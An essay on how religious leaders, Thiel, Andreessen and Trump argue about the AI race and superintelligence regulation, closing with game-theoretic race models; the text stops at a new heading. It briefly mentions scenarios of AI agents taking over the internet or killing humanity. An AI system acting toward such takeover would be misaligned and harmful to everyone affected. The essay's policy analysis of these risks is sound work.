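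The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Rome signatories objected to companies racing to build superintelligence and proposed a "collective moral red line" against developing it until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public", as quoted in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

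These are almost the same conditions. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed both documents. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, helped open the Rome summit and signed the institute's statement. The two texts probably have a common origin, so it would be a mistake to treat them as the work of groups that reached the same conclusion independently.

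Companies may normally build whatever no rule forbids. The institute's statement would reverse this for superintelligence, which nobody could build until both conditions were met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But Moore called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous and immoral (both quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Someone who agrees with Russell could expect the prohibition to end once engineers had solved the safety problem, while someone who agrees with Moore might hope it never ends. The wording suits both views, which may help explain why the signatories include Steve Bannon, the conservative commentator, and Susan Rice, a former Democratic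 national security official (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

The statement doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, how capable a model must be for the prohibition to apply, or who would enforce it. Without an enforcer, the regulatory gap would remain. Benanti has since been more specific. In Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he asked for binding international treaties and red lines under independent oversight.

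The condition about public support would let the public refuse a system even if scientists had shown that it was safe. This resembles Leo's objection that a moral AI is not enough if a few people choose the morality. Along with the statement, the institute published a US poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, interpreted the 5% figure to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want to race under rules.

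Superintelligence was only one subject of the Rome statement. Its signatories set out five principles for AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children. (The National Association of Evangelicals referred to the document as the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", but that is the name of the 2020 pledge that technology companies signed.)

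Participants told Deseret News that the race to create the dominant model was putting machines ahead of protecting children from harm. This is a version of the claim that competition leads developers to do less safety work. The article's examples, such as chatbots that had allegedly prompted children to kill themselves, are evidence of harm but don't show that the race caused it.

The summit's most practical plan was to pressure companies through their customers. Researchers at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities would test how accurately AI models portray religious faith, then publish grades so that believers could choose between products. In May 2026, many of the same people met in Athens and reaffirmed the joint statement, according to the National Association of Evangelicals.

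Gerrit Gong, an apostle and therefore one of the most senior leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, spoke in Athens about competition more directly than the Rome principles do. In *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*, Gong (2026) described a "relentless 'winner takes all' competition" for performance, investment and market share, and warned that AI was concentrating information, technology and capital. He wanted neither profit-seeking companies nor politically motivated governments to decide AI's values.

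Gong wanted guardrails too, but the remedy he described in detail was the universities' benchmark, which he called "a needed start". It addresses only a small part of the problem he raised, because a model could portray every religion fairly even if its developer had rushed its release and dominated the market. The benchmark might still improve how companies treat religion by giving them something else to compete on. Gong mentioned in a note that a new model sometimes shows more religious bias than its predecessor. Evaluators therefore have to repeat their tests for every release, which gets harder as releases become more frequent.

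### Church bodies and other traditions

Outside the Catholic Church, the World Council of Churches has the longest record of official statements about the lack of rules on AI. Its members are mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches. In June 2023 its central committee, the chief governing body between assemblies, adopted a "Statement on the Unregulated Development of Artificial Intelligence" (World Council of Churches (2023)). The committee urged governments to work towards a shared international standard, months before Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty. In June 2026 the central committee's moderator, Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, told the council's executive committee that rules had not developed as quickly as the technology, according to the council.

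The World Council of Churches has paid less official attention to competition. Its *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026) reports that more than 200 people attended an online discussion in February 2026 about the US–China AI arms race and whether international rules could limit it, but holding a panel does not commit any church to a policy. A communique that the council issued with five Christian communions in 2025 was mainly about inequality and called for a "spiritual revolution" against technology's part in deepening it, according to the council's *Faith leaders call for "spiritual revolution" to counter AI-driven global inequality* (2025). The World Association for Christian Communication linked inequality to the race more directly, asking in *Diverse voices speak for digital rights, AI accountability* whether a race dominated by American and Chinese companies was sacrificing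 human rights to the wealth and power of a few.

The Southern Baptist Convention, a large US evangelical denomination, adopted a resolution on AI in June 2023. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* described it as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body. The resolution asked civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use the technology with "the utmost care and discernment". It accepts a role for regulation but does not specify the rules, and its call for care does not settle how fast a company should move when a rival is close behind. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026) did not list AI among the subjects from the convention's June 2026 meeting.

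Albert Mohler and Andrew Walker of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary went further as individuals. They signed "A Future for the Family", a 2025 statement in the magazine *First Things*, alongside Catholic conservatives including Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation. The signatories wanted society "to take back control" of the direction of innovation and turn it towards dignified work and stronger households (quoted in Jones, 2025, *God, Humanity and AI*). They object to where technology is going, and a company could change direction without slowing down.

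The broadest survey of religious views comes from the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious perspectives to the annual meetings of the G20, a group of large economies. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a draft discussion paper, covers ten traditions as well as interfaith groups. Richardson acknowledges that some have made no formal statement and that individual members speak for them. William Jones, one of the paper's three lead writers, runs the Future of Life Institute's religions initiative.

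Several entries provide little evidence about what a religious body thinks. The Hindu entry summarises a diplomatic declaration from a summit hosted by India. The Shinto entry relies largely on a model proposed by Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese official. The Orthodox entry relies largely on a single theologian, Elizabeta Kitanovich, who insists that AI may assist human decisions but never replace them. Richardson says there is no single official Sikh statement.

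Two of the Muslim and Jewish views are relevant to the pace of AI. Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar at Cambridge, argues that individuals and communities must keep the right to refuse AI. David Zvi Kalman, who studies Jewish thought and technology at Harvard, expects Judaism's main contribution to come from communal practice, such as limiting technology on the Sabbath. Both ideas concern adoption, and Sabbath practice shows that people can refuse a technology together, but not that competing labs could jointly hold back.

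Leaders of many of these traditions have formally accepted the general principles of the Rome Call, which include transparency, accountability and privacy but do not cover competition between developers. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed it in January 2023, according to Rome Call's *AI Ethics* (2023). Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh, Shinto and Bahá'í leaders signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024, according to Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace*. Some Hindu and Sikh leaders also supported the call to prohibit superintelligence, Richardson notes. But Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh and Shinto bodies have said little officially about the AI race, its pace or the gaps in its regulation. The Orthodox churches have addressed those gaps mainly through the World Council of Churches.

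Richardson's recommendations to G20 governments include international standards with regulatory oversight, a task force on children, a ban on autonomous weapons and free or much cheaper AI for poorer countries. They do not include a prohibition on superintelligence, although Jones's employer had been campaigning for one. The writers hoped for a constructive dialogue with the Trump administration, which held the G20 presidency and had made AI innovation a priority, and this may explain the omission.

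### Christian writers in September 2026

In early September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI race to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, according to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*. Many Americans already had more ordinary worries about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Fortune (2026), 77% worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates.

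Christian writers disagreed about whether to believe AI companies' calls for caution. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies making these calls just as their investments and share prices looked shaky. Russell Moore, a columnist for the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today*, was more willing to listen, in a column titled *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). The motives Merrifield suspects are a reason to check the companies' warnings, but they don't show that the warnings are false. Merrifield also pointed out that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years, and if he is right, the case for caution doesn't depend on trusting the companies.

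The scientists Evangelicals Now interviewed disagreed about the danger. John Wyatt thought that talk of human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on materialism. He argued that machines could replace humanity only by using robots, and that robots need electricity while humans do not. This answers only the scenario in which robots replace people. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet and cause a financial catastrophe, which would not require robots. Losing electricity would also be harder on people who depend on banks, hospitals or supermarkets than Watts's argument suggests.

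David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, used the story of Babel, as Leo had in May. He applied it to AI companies promising utopia, but also criticised politicians and journalists for their fear of Armageddon. He concluded that people should "tread carefully", which is hard to turn into a policy on how fast labs should work.

### Agreement and disagreement

| Statement | Who backed it | View of competition | Main remedy |
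|---|---|---|---|
| World Council of Churches, June 2023 | Its central committee | Main concern is missing regulation | A shared international standard |
| Southern Baptist resolution, June 2023 | Delegates to the annual meeting | No position on the race | Careful development and regulation |
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Evangelical leaders and other Christians | America must win, but not at any cost | An advisory council |
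| Rome joint statement, October 2025 | Christian and Jewish leaders | Against a race to superintelligence | A red line, and independent evaluation |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, religious leaders and many others | Against a rush to superintelligence | A conditional prohibition |
| G20 Interfaith Forum draft, May 2026 | Three lead writers and other contributors | Wants benefits shared worldwide | International standards and oversight |
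| Gong's Athens speech, May 2026 | One apostle | Critical of "winner takes all" competition | Guardrails and benchmarks |

Nearly everyone making these appeals wants AI to remain a tool under human control. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, made this demand more exactly than most when it asked Congress to require human decision-makers wherever errors are irreversible, including in military targeting and health care triage. A legislator could draft that requirement much more easily than a general duty to keep AI under control. The word "tool" also becomes less helpful as AI agents take on longer tasks. A system that works for days on a goal set by a person could count as a tool or as an autonomous machine, and most of these appeals do not distinguish the two.

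Protecting children attracts similarly wide support. A government that wants to win the AI race can also accept this demand more easily, because a company can restrict a chatbot for teenagers without delaying its next model. Accountability would affect development more. In a paper opposing legal personhood for AI, Richardson proposes making developers and deployers responsible for its effects, which would give them a financial reason to test more before release. Whether this would outweigh the pressure to launch first would depend on how much a court could make them pay.

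The remedies differ mainly in who would have to act. An advisory council needs only the president's approval, and a benchmark needs only researchers and willing customers. A worldwide prohibition needs agreement among competing countries. In a November 2025 letter to Congress, 43 faith leaders defended another route, state law. Someone could support all of these, and Kim's association has defended state laws while he has personally backed the prohibition. But the remedies could conflict if, for example, Congress offered a strong national limit on superintelligence in return for overriding state laws on chatbots. Supporters of both would then have to decide which mattered more.

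None of the statements in the table asks for a general pause. Moore and Rodriguez rejected a slower AI revolution, and Hardin presented the prohibition on superintelligence as an alternative to slowing AI development. The clergy who signed it had therefore asked for a firm limit on what companies may eventually build, but not for slower progress towards it. Amodei, the head of an AI company, called for slower progress in September 2026, which was a more immediate restraint than most of the religious leaders had asked for.

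### Whom the signatures represent

Deseret News reported that the Rome participants came from religions and organisations representing more than 2 billion people. Most of those people must be Catholics, since the Church has about 1.4 billion members. The Catholic leaders the newspaper named were Benanti, two members of Notre Dame's law school and a priest from a pontifical university. None of them can commit the Church to a policy, and the encyclical Leo published seven months later does not include the red line. The 2 billion figure is therefore a better guide to how many people the signatories might reach than to how many agree with them.

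Signatures on the letter to Trump also carry very different weight. The 32 names on the institute's page include a man who describes himself as "Christian and father" and Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Clay's title shows that he holds an important office, but not that his denomination voted for the letter. Kristine Torjesen's signature on the Rome statement is clearer because she said she was signing on behalf of BioLogos, the faith-and-science think tank she leads.

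The Southern Baptists held a vote, which is stronger evidence of consensus. A former head of the convention's ethics commission wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that delegates approved the 2023 resolution overwhelmingly. He added that resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist, though he considered them a serious indicator of consensus at the time. The World Council of Churches' position also came from a decision by an elected governing body. Both organizations took milder positions than Kim and Johnnie Moore did as individual signatories. Wording that must win a vote among many churches is likely to be more cautious than a statement an individual chooses to sign.

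A survey of church members could show whether they agree with the stronger position. The institute's published figure of 64% is for Americans as a whole, so it doesn't measure how many evangelicals agree with Kim and Moore about superintelligence, or how many would still agree if they thought China would build it first.

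## Religious and political arguments for competing

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, thinks Pope Leo XIV's appeals could hold back the United States but not China. He also argues that global regulation of AI could turn into a tyranny. He describes himself as a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He has become the most prominent free-market Christian critic of the encyclical. Other critics say that delay leads to deaths, or that churches know too little about technology to advise on it. President Trump has called the fear of rogue AI a hoax.

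### China and the pope's audience

Peter Thiel said on a podcast in September 2026, "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope." He thought that people in the United States might listen, in which case Pope Leo's encyclical was in effect "working for the Communist party". He stopped short of calling Leo an agent and instead called him a "useful idiot", according to Constantin (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*. Thiel had made the same argument at the Aspen Ideas Festival that summer, where the audience laughed, according to National Catholic Reporter.

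One argument for competing is that the first country to build very capable AI gains a large and perhaps lasting advantage. On this view, moral appeals work best where citizens can criticise their government and vote it out, so an appeal addressed to the whole world will mostly restrain democracies, and a one-party state that censors its press will take the lead. In *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity*, Bär summarises Thiel as complaining that democracies constrain themselves unnecessarily while authoritarian states develop AI without restraint. If the argument is right, anyone who cares about human dignity, as Leo does, would have a moral reason to want the democracies to stay ahead.

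Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez accepted much of this when they told Trump in 2025 that America must win. Vice President J.D. Vance, a Catholic, also raised the problem that year in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, when he asked whether China would pause if the United States did. Trump has put the first premise most bluntly. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in a post quoted by Munroe (2026), in *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*

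Leo wants governments to make agreements, and Beijing could sign one for its own reasons, even though Thiel is surely right that the Chinese Communist Party will not take instructions from a pope. Charles Camosy, a Catholic ethicist, argued for this approach in the Washington Examiner's *The AI arms race*, calling collective international agreement "the only thing that can release the pressure" on companies and states. There is a little evidence that China might be interested. Winfield reported that when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said that AI should be "always under human control", and he and Trump agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security. Neither step required much of China, and exploring a mechanism is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspections.

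Leo had already attacked what he calls "false realism" in paragraphs 204 and 205 of the encyclical. Applied to the AI race, his criticism is that people who call competition inevitable help to sustain it through their own choices. Each government cites the other's programme as the reason for its own, and neither finds out whether the other would stop. This is a good reply to anyone who treats China's refusal as inevitable, but a weaker one to an official whose offer has been turned down or who couldn't tell if China cheated. Leo doesn't know any better than Thiel what Beijing would do. The game-theoretic version of the rival argument also assumes that the players can't make an enforceable agreement, so its strength depends largely on whether they can.

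The argument also has less force for a country that is well ahead. In the post that Munroe quotes, Trump said that the United States was leading China and everyone else. If so, American labs could use part of their lead for testing without falling behind. A supporter of speed could answer that nobody knows how long the lead is. They could add that slower adoption, which Leo defends in some cases, would waste it, because a country gains little power from AI systems that its companies and agencies don't use.

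Thiel and Leo would disagree even if they knew exactly how China would behave. Thiel compares the two possible winners and prefers the United States, which is reasonable for a believer in religious freedom. Leo objects to anyone using AI to dominate others. He could agree that Chinese domination would be worse and still refuse to help the United States dominate.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel's other argument is older than the encyclical and more original. He set it out in an October 2024 interview, published as Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), and it goes roughly like this:

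1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each cause a worldwide catastrophe.
2. People who fear these dangers will want an authority able to stop dangerous technology everywhere.
3. Only an undemocratic world state could do that.
4. If a world state became totalitarian, nobody could reverse it.
5. A totalitarian world government therefore belongs on the list of catastrophic risks, and is as serious as the others.

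He does not claim that AI is safe, but he worries that a cure for the danger would be "going from the frying pan into the fire". In the same interview he said he believed that effective altruists were "winning the argument" about AI in Silicon Valley. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. He has since become more hostile to it. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he said in closed lectures in Nashville in autumn 2026 that the movement's ideology had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

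The Antichrist, in Christian tradition, is a final tyrant who opposes Christ before the end of the world. In his 2025 San Francisco lectures, Thiel described a modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", Reason reports. This figure would talk constantly about Armageddon and win power by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel called the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and two early writers on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, "legionnaires of the Antichrist". The investor Joe Lonsdale, who has known Thiel for almost 25 years, defends his approach in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, arguing in the subtitle that "old models help us think about new problems".

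*The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay by Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, is often cited for this argument but barely contains it. The essay is about Pope Benedict XVI's interest in the end times and his dispute with the theologian Hans Küng. It mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and does not name Leo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presented the essay as a portrait of the Antichrist as a technology regulator. The case against AI regulation is in Thiel's lectures and interviews.

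Thiel's two arguments form a dilemma. Rules that leave out China would give China the lead, while rules that include it would need an enforcer with power over both superpowers, which would be the beginning of a world state. An opponent has to show that rules can work without leading to either result.

The third step is the most open to challenge. States have enforced some global rules without creating a world government. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI would be harder to police, because the technology is worth far more to its owners and a government could hide a training run more easily than a chemical industry. That makes intrusive inspections more likely, and Thiel has a point that inspectors with access to every large data centre would hold a great deal of power. Catholic teaching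 offers a safeguard in subsidiarity, but the principle leaves open who would stop an international body from taking on more than it needs.

Some theologians reject the religious side of the argument. Thiel is interested in the *katechon*, the Greek word in the second letter to the Thessalonians for whatever holds the Antichrist back, and thinks a political power might play that part. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced him to the political use of the idea decades ago through the work of the German jurist Carl Schmitt. But in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) traces the idea to archaic religion and denies that Christians need an empire to protect them. He draws on René Girard, the philosopher who also taught Thiel to think about these questions. Girard thought that sincere faith and practice could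 restrain evil well enough. If Palaver is right, Christians have no religious duty to help America win. Paolo Benanti, who signed the statement against superintelligence, compared Thiel's plan for lectures in Rome to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026).

Thiel's own sources also fit his opponents' case rather well. In the verse about "peace and safety", sudden destruction comes upon the people who say those words. The verse therefore describes someone who dismisses a danger at least as well as someone who warns of one. Thiel and Wolfe also use Vladimir Solovyov's story of the Antichrist, published in 1900, at length. Solovyov's villain promises peace, but an elder exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ, as Lichtenberg recounts. A pope who calls for AI regulation could easily profess his faith in Christ, so that question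 would not expose him as the Antichrist.

Lichtenberg's own objection is that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. This is a reason for suspicion, though Thiel's conclusion could serve his financial interests and still be true. The better objection in the same article is that treating regulators as servants of the Antichrist prevents any debate about whether a particular rule is good.

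The fear of world tyranny is also hard to reconcile with the wish for an American victory. Thiel told his San Francisco audience that the United States was a natural candidate both for the *katechon* and for the Antichrist, the "ground zero of the one-world state". Douthat has suggested to him that Palantir's surveillance technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. If the winner of the AI race wins everything, a victorious America would have the unchecked power that Thiel fears a global regulator would have.

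### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the humanitarian case for speed in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He counted deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. If slower development delays a cure from 2030 to 2032, people whom the cure would have saved die in between. Religious critics of AI should take this argument seriously, since healing the sick is among their oldest duties. Andreessen has also mocked Pope Leo XIV with a meme, according to a summary of a report by Lepore, in *Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical Warns of AI's Threat to Human Values*.

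Thiel's version concerns war as well as medicine. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his argument that people fight over a fixed pool of resources when economies stagnate. On this account, AI looks like the only source of technological growth in the near future, so societies should accept somewhat more risk from it in exchange for growth. Leo thinks the AI race makes war easier, but on Thiel's view slowing down could make war more likely.

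Andreessen's argument about lives depends on a low estimate of the danger from AI as well as a high estimate of its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million preventable deaths. With a little over 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.4 percentage points. People who put that chance at 10% will think a year of safety work could easily achieve this, but someone who puts it at one in a million can't accept the delay, because there is hardly any risk to remove.

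Leo accepts the benefits. "We can embrace the technological progress that alleviates suffering," he wrote, provided that people keep their capacity for relationship and love, as quoted in Weirton Daily Times' *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed*. But the humanitarian argument challenges his defense of slower adoption, because a hospital that delays using a good diagnostic system loses patients it could have saved. The harm from slower development of the most capable general models is less certain, because hospitals could keep using existing tools. Leo's best answer is the rigorous evaluation he asks for in the same passage, since a hospital can't know that a system saves lives until someone has tested it.

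Part of this disagreement is about values. Delay harms patients who die waiting for a cure, while an uncontrolled system would endanger everybody, including people who never agreed to the risk. Adding up expected deaths treats the two losses as interchangeable. A Christian who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent could reject that calculation even when it favours speed. But that principle would also rule out many ordinary public decisions, so it needs some limit.

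### What a pope can know about AI

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum questioned Pope Leo's competence when he complained of "tech editorializing", but he gave little argument. Other conservatives were more interested in the other subjects Leo had written about. Welborn (2026), in *AI, Papal Encyclicals, and Eternal Hubris*, complained about the letter's length and political themes.

Catholic teaching itself offers a stronger objection. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the Second Vatican Council warned lay people not to imagine that their pastors are always experts with a concrete solution to every problem. A pope can teach that weapons must stay under human control, but whether an American liability law would send AI companies abroad is a question for economists. On this view, Leo's mistake in his letter would be to mix predictions, on which he has no authority, with the moral principles he has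 authority to teach. Catholics who respect the principles might then feel bound by the predictions too.

The competence objection works best against specific policies, so the letter's lack of detail protects Leo from the charge of overreach, though it is a weakness for a legislator who wants instructions. The objection also applies to businesspeople, since experience in venture capital doesn't make anyone an authority on the Antichrist or on the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party.

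Vance disagreed with Burgum. He had read only parts of the encyclical but said "it sounds very profound" and was what one would hope for from a leader of the church, the Weirton Daily Times reported. In his interview with Douthat a year earlier, he had said that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. Thiel, who helped launch Vance's political career, has said he worries that the vice president is "too close to the Pope", and that he hopes for more conflicts between them. Thiel fears a fusion of church and state, which he sees as another route to world tyranny.

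Thiel later also questioned Leo's sincerity, telling his Nashville audience that the pope "needed something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals", Tuddenham reports. The scandals have damaged the Church's moral authority, so some listeners will reasonably trust Leo less. But he could be right about AI whatever his reasons for talking about it. The motive Thiel describes also doesn't explain why Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed a slowdown in September, even though each runs a company that sells AI.

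### The "hoax" and Leo's reply

On 14 September 2026, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" on his social network. He said it was a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into cities. He compared these fears to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects, according to an Agence France-Presse story, *Truth Social posts* (RTL Today, 2026). Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had made the debate over AI safety starkly personal.

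Trump also claimed to be a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In the post that Munroe quotes, Trump said the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and had stopped them from doing bad things, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

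These claims are in tension, because if AI companies have been doing dangerous things that a president had to stop, the danger is not wholly a hoax. Trump may mean that ordinary misconduct is real but human extinction is fantasy, which would be consistent and is a view many scientists hold. Even so, a safeguard that depends on one president's judgement ends when he leaves office. Munroe, writing in a Reformed Christian magazine, was reminded of Trump's old line "I alone can fix it" and blamed evangelical voters for putting him in power.

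Leo answered two weeks later, speaking to reporters on the flight home from France on 28 September. Without naming Trump, he asked people to take the experts' concerns seriously and denied that these were "fake news" spread for financial or other gain, as some people had alleged. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said. Winfield quotes him as saying that denying it would happen and closing one's eyes was "probably not the most responsible way" to proceed.

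His reply is about how to act when experts disagree, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk. A government can investigate a danger without thinking it likely, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. To justify not looking, Trump would need to be almost certain that the experts were wrong. But the reply settles very little about the race, because Leo proposed only more meetings. Someone who shared his concern could attend one and then argue that America must reach safe superintelligence before China builds an unsafe one.

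### Facts and values in dispute

Better information could settle part of this debate. If the notification mechanism is created, China's conduct will be easier to judge, because a government that reports its accidents promptly is a better candidate for a treaty than one that hides them. The size of the risk is also a factual question, although there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate it. Careless reporting makes the risk harder to judge. For example, Munroe wrote that the leaders of AI companies had put the chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade at 10%, which looks like a garbled version of one Anthropic researcher's estimate for the next ten years.

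Other differences would remain no matter how much information people had. If China accepted inspections and kept its word, Thiel would lose his argument about China but would still object to the inspectors. If everyone knew that America would win and that no AI system would ever escape control, Trump would have no reason left to hesitate, but Leo would still want to know what America meant to do with its victory.

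## What formal models say about races and safety

Many people who share Pope Leo's worries argue that competition makes AI developers careless, though he did not make that argument himself. Because the claim is about incentives, economists and philosophers have been able to express it mathematically. Their models can show what would have to be true for a race to reduce safety and what someone would have to change to prevent that, but not how companies actually behave.

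### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so each precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

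A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For example, an American who thought a Chinese victory was no better than a catastrophe would have an enmity of 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. So teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They also take fewer when μ is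 small, because skimping on safety is then enough to overtake a more capable team.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A team far ahead can be careful and still win, but one almost level with a rival takes almost no precautions. This supports the view that a country well ahead of China can do more testing.

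Setting μ to 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, and adding teams usually increases the risk. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Public knowledge of capabilities isn't always more dangerous than private knowledge. With μ and e both at 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk if they know both capabilities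 and 78% if each knows only its own.

The information here is about capability, so the result is not an argument against publishing safety tests. The model also assumes that precautions slow development, so it can't be used as evidence that they do.

### Two labs, careful or fast

A smaller, invented example shows more clearly where a moral appeal could have an effect. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast. Each lab's expected value is (1 − p) × w × 10 − p × L, where p is the chance of disaster, w is the lab's chance of winning if there is no disaster, 10 is the value of winning and L is what the lab would lose in a disaster.

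| A lab's situation | Chance of disaster | Chance of winning | Payoff if L = 2 | Payoff if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Fast, rival careful | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Careful, rival fast | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Fast, rival fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | −1.0 |

When L is 2, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab does better by being fast whether its rival is careful (5.0 against 4.3) or fast (2.2 against 0.8), so both go fast and get 2.2 each, although they would get 4.3 each if both were careful.

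When L is 10, a lab does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful (3.5 against 2.6) or fast (−1.0 against −1.6). Once both labs are careful or both are fast, neither has a reason to change. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so this is sometimes called a trust dilemma.

The switch comes at L = 5.5, where a lab facing a careful rival is indifferent between care and speed because 4.5 − 0.1L equals 5.6 − 0.3L. A lab facing a fast rival is indifferent at L = 16, where 1.4 − 0.3L equals 3.0 − 0.4L. Above 16, care is better whatever the rival does.

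Scholars disagree about which of these games the real race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating it as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and looks for the costs at which a selfish state would choose to pause. In the invented example, the disagreement is only about the size of L.

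A larger L also means lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues set the payoff for winning at 1 and for disaster at 0. On that scale, the example has an enmity of 10/(10 + L), which is 0.83 when L is 2 and 0.5 when L is 10. So persuading a lab that a disaster would be worse has the same effect as persuading it that a rival's victory would be less bad.

### Exhortation, assurance and enforcement

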